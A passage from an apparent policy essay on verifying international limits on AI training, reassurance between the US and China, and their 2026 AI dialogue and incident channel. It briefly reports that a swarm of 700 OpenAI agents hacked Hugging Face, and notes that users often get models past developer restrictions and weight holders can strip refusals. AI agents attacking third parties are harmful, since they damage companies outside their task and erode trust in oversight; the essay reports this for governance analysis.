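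New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and shipping, and check that it arrives at a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for the next few years. Tracking would also have to cover the chips China makes for itself, which would require Beijing to open its factories to inspectors.

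A registry of this kind lists where chips are and who owns them, but contains nothing about models or data. Baker and colleagues regard its contents as much less sensitive than records of how the chips are used. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chips could eventually report their own locations by replying to messages from servers around the world. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds of a server's message must come from within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted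 the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Existing chips do not protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but could identify the facilities that house them for only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could be traced, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for three of the example's 90-day runs at once.

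Satellites can help find missing chips without the permission of the country being observed. A site that uses more than 10 megawatts has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a fairly small building. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A one-megawatt site has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Electricity records have similar limits, since aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

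The 90-day run would be hard to miss at a single site, and satellites should detect the three-year run there too. But if the operator of the three-year run split its 26,000 chips among six sites, each site would draw about 6 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary building. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might train a large model together. Even for a single site, Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They consider detecting hidden facilities the part of verification most likely to fail as limits are lowered.

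### Inspections and records from chips

Inspectors inside a declared data centre could already count the chips, seal doors, install cameras and confirm that equipment is switched off. A complete shutdown is the easiest limit to verify, but the same chips usually serve customers, so most agreements would need a way to tell permitted work from hidden training. Inspectors cannot tell the difference by looking at the machines, and if they could read the files, they might steal the model.

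Chips could keep the records themselves using secure boot, a feature that restricts them to approved system software. That software could log a chip's work and sign the log with a secret key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. An inspector could thus test a developer's model without seeing the model itself or revealing the test questions. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already run jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation.

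That experiment involved organisations that wanted it to succeed. Baker and colleagues expect that a hostile state could hack the current versions, and a government would have good reason to distrust a chip that its rival had designed or manufactured. Governments could instead attach a separate secure processor to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of this in less than two years. Most of the other technical methods in their report also needed years of research.

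### Taps and repeat calculations

A network tap copies the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Foreign inspectors could not be allowed to read this data, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes giving them only hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The developer keeps the original data. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the developer must put the matching data into a guarded computer that checks it and reports only whether it complied with the rules.

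Sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, whether there are a million records or a trillion. The developer can also monitor every hash as it leaves to make sure that the inspectors' equipment isn't sending out anything else. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Because their tap sits between the data centre and the outside world, it would catch an attempt to take out the results of hidden training, but would not directly catch the training itself.

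To check a declared training run, inspectors can repeat part of it. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, and the inspectors pick a stretch at random and rerun the training from one saved version to the next. If the declared data and code do not produce the declared weights, the declaration is false. The rerun uses the developer's most valuable secrets, so it has to take place on a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

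In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the developer's government, the inspecting government and a third party each supply a separate machine. All three machines would do the same calculation inside the developer's data centre, and the result would be released only if they agreed. Their results would have to match exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya argues that another machine can reproduce a result exactly if the developer records a few details, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

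### Tests of power meters and bandwidth limits

Several groups tested simpler methods in 2026. One is to cap how fast machines can exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does, because every copy of the model has to share what it has learned. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured both on two linked machines with two chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the machines, around 100,000 times more than the roughly 10 kilobytes per second sent when answering questions. They propose a cap of one megabyte per second, which would make forbidden training extremely slow.

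The cap on data traffic withstood a training method that cut traffic about a hundredfold. Inspectors see only how much data moves, so they learn almost nothing else. But loading a model onto the machines exceeds the cap, so the rules would need an exception that a cheater might exploit, and future training methods may need even less traffic.

Power sensors are attractive because a developer cannot alter their readings with software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply and recorded its readings while the chip did permitted work. A program that had learned only from these recordings caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It was much easier to defeat during set-up. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm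 threshold, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run would trigger. Nobody has tested this on a real cluster.

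One meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper and less intrusive. Frontier training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Varying the work done in each cycle to an extreme degree hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise roughly doubled to quadrupled the computing needed. Other equipment with a similar power rhythm would also set off the detector.

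Power readings are much worse at measuring how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers and formats involved. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers found that a total energy reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the amount of hidden work they could not rule out fell to about 6 percent in the best case.

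In a large country with a million chips, even 6 percent equals the work of about 60,000 chips, enough for 10^27 operations in about 16 months. An operator would struggle to combine such scattered capacity into one training run, but inspectors could not rule this out from the power readings alone.

All these tests are small compared with a frontier data centre. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that will invite skilled attackers to try to break such methods. The company says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not yet good enough for a treaty.

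### What people can reveal

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and they could reveal hidden data centres, false declarations and forbidden training. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 500 people know and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If a government limits the secret to 50 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls to 5 percent.

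An employee could disclose far more than an inspector needs, so Baker and colleagues recommend private channels for narrowly defined reports. They also consider better lie detection, which could make interviews more useful but could easily be abused by governments. Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the other side's consent, but they may be unwilling to share it, which makes a public accusation less convincing.

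### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks declared nuclear material with measurements, seals and cameras. Before 1991 it paid much less attention to undeclared sites, and Iraq ran its secret enrichment programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the older system.

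The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. American inspectors also lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Votkinsk made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray large containers leaving the factory.

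Because the 1991 START treaty limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, it required more detailed counting. The two sides exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, then checked samples at short notice. Under its successor, New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile of their choice while covers hid the warheads' shape.

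Both governments could accept the inspections because both wanted the agreements and the intrusion was mutual and limited. Inspectors checked one narrow question on each visit, the hosts could hide anything irrelevant to it, and satellites had already photographed most of the sites. For AI, monitors at the gates of chip factories would resemble those at Votkinsk, and hashes would serve much the same purpose as the warhead covers. Cankaya points to another precedent, an American system called CIVET that analysed the radiation from a warhead and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no result.

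AI is harder to inspect than missiles. An intermediate-range missile has no civilian use, whereas most work in a data centre is civilian. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, whereas better software reduces the computing power needed for a given AI capability every year. According to AMC Insights (2026), chemical weapons inspection rules from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, but AI's capabilities change every six to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its methods continually. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nuclear safeguards took decades to build and still have significant gaps.

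### When the project belongs to the state

A government that runs its own AI project can open the site to inspectors, install taps, and order the staff to keep records and answer inspectors' questions. It would have more trouble imposing these measures on a private company. American law, for example, lets the owner of a private chemical plant turn away international weapons inspectors until officials obtain a warrant. China could probably order its private laboratories to cooperate without owning them. A national project might also gather most of a country's frontier chips in a few places, leaving inspectors fewer sites to monitor.

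But a classified project has much more to hide. Its models may have been trained on secret military data, and its chips may also run cyber operations. A rival could even detect military preparations from the amount of network traffic. The project's staff would have passed loyalty checks and could go to prison for talking, so they would be less likely to blow the whistle. A government can also help its laboratory cheat by providing spare electricity, false company names and support from its spies. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire.

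The government could reduce the conflict by training its large models at inspected sites and adapting the finished models for military use at a small secret one. In the example, a secret site with 1,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year, or just over 1 percent of the limit. Inspectors would not need to know what happened inside as long as they could confirm that nobody had added chips. This would work much less well with a limit of 10^24 operations, which the site could reach in about a month.

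Taps and sensors are easier to accept before a laboratory handles secrets than afterwards, so a government that plans to classify its project later could install them first. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high under an American national project and low under an internationally verified halt. These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a halt and assume that governments can make one work. They also think it is worth researching how to move from a national project to a safer arrangement. That move would be easier if the project were built for inspection.

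### The dispute over whether AI can be verified

The most thorough rejection of AI verification in 2026 came from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. A model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any change that an inspector could see. They add that nobody can usefully inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. (By the paper's own account, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

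The point about legal briefs is a good objection to rules on how people use a model, but less so to a limit on training, since inspectors would need to know only whether a large run had taken place. Although weights are easy to copy and hide, the 320,000 chips needed to produce them quickly are not. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, which would require much of the same tracking. They also describe serious gaps in current export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted chips would go, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. These cases are evidence that chip tracking needs far more work, but that is as much a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's own policy as for an agreement to limit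 training.

They also point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union violated arms control agreements. They expect that China would cheat too, while American courts would make American companies obey. But they acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. Better inspections would not have solved that problem, and they would not solve it for AI. An agreement would need penalties that both sides believed would be enforced, such as the loss of chip supplies or the other side's immediate release from its own limits.

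Supporters of verification don't promise to catch every violation. Cankaya's standard is that cheating should not be worth the risk, so the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, must exceed the expected gain. If getting caught would mean a loss of 100 and successful cheating a gain of 50, a detection chance above 50 percent is enough. If a secret model would bring a gain of 200, even certain detection is not enough unless it comes in time to stop the training run. People who think a small lead in AI could be decisive therefore have to demand much stricter verification than those who don't.

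Slow cheating gives inspectors more time. If they had a 20 percent chance of discovering a hidden training run in each three-month period, they would have a 93 percent chance of discovering it within three years. The cheater would also spend those years using ageing chips while everyone else's methods improved. A fast run would finish before most investigations, but it would need hundreds of megawatts and would be far more visible. The greatest danger is a run that efficiency gains have made both fast and small.

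Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than Dodge and Hochberg, and think states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice by letting inspectors into data centres while engineers finish less intrusive tools. That would require access that neither the United States nor China has offered. The methods available soonest also depend heavily on people. Employees, journalists and courts are much freer to expose a violation in the United States than in China, so an agreement that relied mainly on these methods would check the United States more thoroughly, which is the imbalance Dodge and Hochberg fear. Taps, sensors and chip counts would work more equally in both countries, but most of them are not ready.

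## Reassurance and crisis communication between governments

Inspections can reveal what a rival's AI project can do, but a government that fears for its survival also wants to know what the rival intends. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to gain overwhelming power through AI and use it to end China's independence, they might attack before that happened.

Patell and Guest describe a policy they call "restraint," under which the United States would still develop powerful AI and might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, but would commit in advance not to use that advantage to destroy other states. They ask how the United States could persuade those states that it would keep this commitment.

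### How much reassurance is enough

In one model, a rival state loses c if it starts a preventive war and V if it waits and the leading state destroys it. The rival therefore attacks when it estimates that the chance of destruction is above c/V. If c is 30 and V is 100, the threshold is 30 percent.

The rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will destroy it depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it. Suppose the rival will go to war if it puts that chance above 30 percent. If it is certain of the first two conditions and puts the chance of use at 80 percent, reassurance that lowers the chance of use to 50 percent will not prevent war. But if the rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it, the same reassurance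 lowers the overall chance of destruction from 45 percent to 28 percent, which is enough to prevent war.

Patell and Guest think real governments will have doubts like these, so even partial reassurance could be very useful. A promise also may not need to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to feel safe only until then.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Promises alone do little to reassure other governments, because an aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one. A costly signal is an action that gives others a reason to believe a promise because of what the government sacrifices or risks by taking it. Patell and Guest draw four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations.

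| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty, which would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Placing valuable assets with a third party |

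The troops and the base are standard examples of showing willingness to fight, but sunk and installment costs work badly for showing restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its rivals. A peaceful government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 80, because it would also gain the 50 from dominance. China therefore could not tell a peaceful government from an aggressive one by seeing it pay.

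Tying hands can work without revealing which kind of government is in power. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were greater than 50, even an aggressive government would keep it. But it is hard to find anyone who could impose that penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to gain, and foreign governments could do little to a state that already dominated them.

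A reducible cost can reassure a rival without depending on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it did not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked a rival. Chips suit this purpose better than money, which the third country would eventually have to return, leaving the United States free to attack the next day. A powerful aggressor might retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival. The arrangement would also make the chips easier to steal or sabotage, so the United States would have to value China's confidence very highly to accept it.

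### When power and intentions change

Two problems weaken all these signals, one of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty of 60 outweighs a gain of 50 today, but if AI raised the gain to 500, the same penalty would hardly matter. A deposit that looks enormous now might also be trivial if AI made the economy many times larger. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful.

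The other problem, type shift, is that intentions change. A president may sincerely promise restraint but then lose an election, or find the promise less attractive once domination is within reach. Suppose each new president has a 20 percent chance of being willing to destroy a rival. Over three presidents, the chance that at least one is willing is 49 percent. Even if China completely trusted the first president, it would still have good reason to worry about the next two.

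### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would deal with both problems by making the attack impossible. For example, the United States might build only models that could not design weapons for a disarming attack, or that would refuse to, no matter who asked.

Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals. A rival would also have to believe that no secret model existed. Even a model that never worked on weapons directly could do useful scientific research that led to them, and a restrained model might help build an unrestrained successor. Designing models to preserve the restriction in every later generation would create a new danger, because people could not correct a mistake in the restriction.

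Governments could instead build the restriction into the weapons themselves. An "active shield" would fire only after detecting an attack, to prevent its owner from using it to strike first. But the owner might feed it false evidence of an attack, and an enemy might hide a real one. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory, would be harder to fool because it depends only on the missile's location. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal.

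Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to American military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. An enemy that could fake evidence of a strike could disable those data centres at will. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

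### What the United States could do now

Several weaker measures need no new technology. A state-run AI project would make some of them easier to adopt, but it would often make them less credible to China.

A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. The United States could require these documents to include respect for other states' sovereignty. In a state project, officials could write the rule themselves, but they could also delete it in secret. If a private company publishes its specification, outsiders can compare it with the model's behaviour, and the company might object publicly to a change.

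A president could try to reassure other governments by appointing military and political leaders with a record of using force sparingly. If the state owned the AI laboratory, the president could also appoint the people who run it. But the next president could replace them, so these appointments do little to address the risk that the government's intentions will change.

**Internal use rules.** The government could limit access to models without the sovereignty rule, require an audit whenever someone removed it, and make changes through a public process. A single state laboratory could apply these rules more consistently than several companies. Secrecy is again the obstacle, because an audit cannot reassure a foreign government that doesn't know about it.

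The Pentagon uses special access programmes to protect its most secret weapons. If a programme has "waived" status, the defence secretary can leave information about it out of the usual reports and share it with only a few leaders and staff of the congressional committees. Patell and Guest propose ending that status for weapons developed with AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. A state AI project would probably put more of its work into these programmes, which would make the reform more important but officials less willing to accept it.

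Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. The law would have to cover AI-enabled strikes, which might involve no soldiers and end in minutes. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress would also have to close exceptions that can delay or limit what it learns about covert action. Nationalization would weaken this measure least, because the law would apply equally to models from companies and state laboratories.

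Any of these steps could backfire by suggesting that the United States expects a dramatic new weapon soon. Their credibility also depends on how China sees American presidents act. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, which makes a promise based on congressional control less convincing.

The measures also apply largely to the United States. China has no independent legislature that could hold its leader to a promise, so a Chinese pledge of restraint would depend more on inspections or on assets held abroad.

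### Building AI together

Another approach is to give potential rivals a share in the leading project. Such proposals usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Forethought later suggested Intelsat as a model.

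A shared project could ease the power shift problem because no member would gain the whole advantage. It could also save money and remove a reason to cut corners on safety. But neither precedent fits well. CERN's founding agreement excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available, so it has few secrets to protect. An AI laboratory would have to guard its model weights while employing people from many countries. If each of 20 member governments had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 33 percent.

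Control would be just as difficult. Intelsat gave its members votes according to their investment and use, and the American member began with about 61 percent. The founders later capped any member's share at 40 percent. Weighted voting made it easier for the United States to join, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. A joint AI project with an American majority would likewise offer China little protection. With equal votes, the United States would have to give up its lead before it knew whether China would keep the agreement. Under either arrangement, the country that hosted the computers could seize them.

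Members of a shared development project might also run secret projects of their own, so shared development needs much the same verification as a limit on training. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but it would have kept its bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and continued building its own. Shared development looks more practical among allies. It would reduce competition between them, but Beijing could see it as a larger American project.

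A government that owned its country's leading laboratory could offer foreign partners a share without first persuading private shareholders. If it had classified the work, however, it would have more to hide from those partners.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have had little official diplomacy on AI. They held official talks in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two leaders discussed the idea at that meeting but did not formalise it.

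On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although the two governments had met on AI in 2024. Four days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Standing beside him that day, Xi said AI should always remain under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) concludes that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy.

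The two governments published their agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text refers to "Super Intelligence" and says the next exchange will take place "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to AI and says "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), like the Chinese text, used "artificial intelligence". This difference could cause confusion in an urgent warning, though it is harmless in a press release.

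Bessent described the plans for the next exchange on November 10. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected officials to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Trump said he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the two leaders' reported understanding on military decisions would work.

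Competition continued during the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

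### Who would answer the incident channel?

The channel is meant for serious incidents involving either country's models, but neither government has publicly defined an incident. It is also unclear what a notification would contain (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). As of November 17, public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

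Lim and Kok report that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A narrow definition of the incidents that trigger an alert would exclude this one because the target was a private company outside both governments' military networks, but a broad definition would also include so many lesser cases that officials might stop reading the alerts.

Bessent and He, who negotiated the channel, are both economic officials. In an emergency, the people who understood the incident would more likely work for a laboratory, an intelligence agency or the armed forces. In the 2024 talks, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side instead, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese side treated those talks more as part of stabilising the whole relationship. Asia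 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, set thresholds and act on the results.

China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). If an AI agent entered a military network, officials might not know which line to use. The two governments could resolve this by agreeing beforehand to send the same first message on both lines.

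Governments can only warn each other about accidents they know of, and Australia's government took months to learn of the Medicare breach. Unless American companies have to inform their own government quickly, officials might not learn of an accident in time to use a crisis line to Beijing. Lim and Kok quote the researcher Manoj Harjani, who considers private companies a missing part of the arrangement. A state laboratory would remove that gap, since its managers would already report to officials. But those officials might delay a warning that would reveal a secret project or embarrass the president.

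### Hotlines that nobody answers

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. It carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think. According to The Watch, a US military magazine, the Americans used the line in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken as hostile.

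American lines to China have a much worse record. For several days after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. War on the Rocks argues that American officials expect swift replies to hotline messages because of their experience with Moscow, and that Beijing does not share this expectation. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but China cut off direct military dialogue in 2022. The dialogue had begun to resume by January 2024 (Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*).

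Some of the delay comes from China's chain of command. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society told Semafor, in *Xi Jinping meets Jake Sullivan*, that leaders in Beijing must approve everything the Chinese military says, at any level. Refusing a call can also be a way to show anger.

Silence is therefore easy to misread. In the earlier example of an AI agent in a military hospital's records, Chinese officials expected silence after only 20 percent of accidents, so a day without a report raised their estimate of an ordered attack from 50 to 82 percent. If American officials judged a Chinese intrusion the same way, they would also reach 82 percent, but if China stayed silent after 80 percent of accidents, the correct estimate would be 53 percent. American officials could then retaliate for an accident that went unreported because nobody in Beijing had authority to call.

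Both governments could reduce this risk with little effort. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua quoted by Lim and Kok, recommends named contacts, categories of incident and agreed emergency procedures. Duty officers could also have standing permission to send a basic reply, such as "we have received this and are investigating", without waiting for political approval. Regular tests would show whether someone answers when a message is sent.

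Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks. They find that such dialogues last when the meetings are routine, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Narrow talks may continue through a year of poor relations, but they cannot resolve the larger fear of what a government would do with a decisive lead in AI.

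A hotline can help leaders interpret an incident over hours or days, but it is too slow to stop an automated exchange that lasts seconds.

### The wider proposals of November 2026

Other governments have tried to bring more countries into these arrangements. None of the three main proposals of November 2026 would by itself legally limit American or Chinese AI development.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

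On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call is not binding, and states would have to negotiate the framework and decide whether it had legal force. The US government rejects global control of AI.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Andy Burnham will seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact has a better chance than the Paris Call of reaching the states that matter most here. But G20 declarations are not treaties, and Stan reports that the United States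 has already asked the group not to govern AI.

China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that China presents it as a way to share AI more widely. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Any agreement that combined safety rules with American chip controls would face that objection. Incident reporting avoids much of this objection, because a country can warn others about a dangerous accident without giving up any chips or models.
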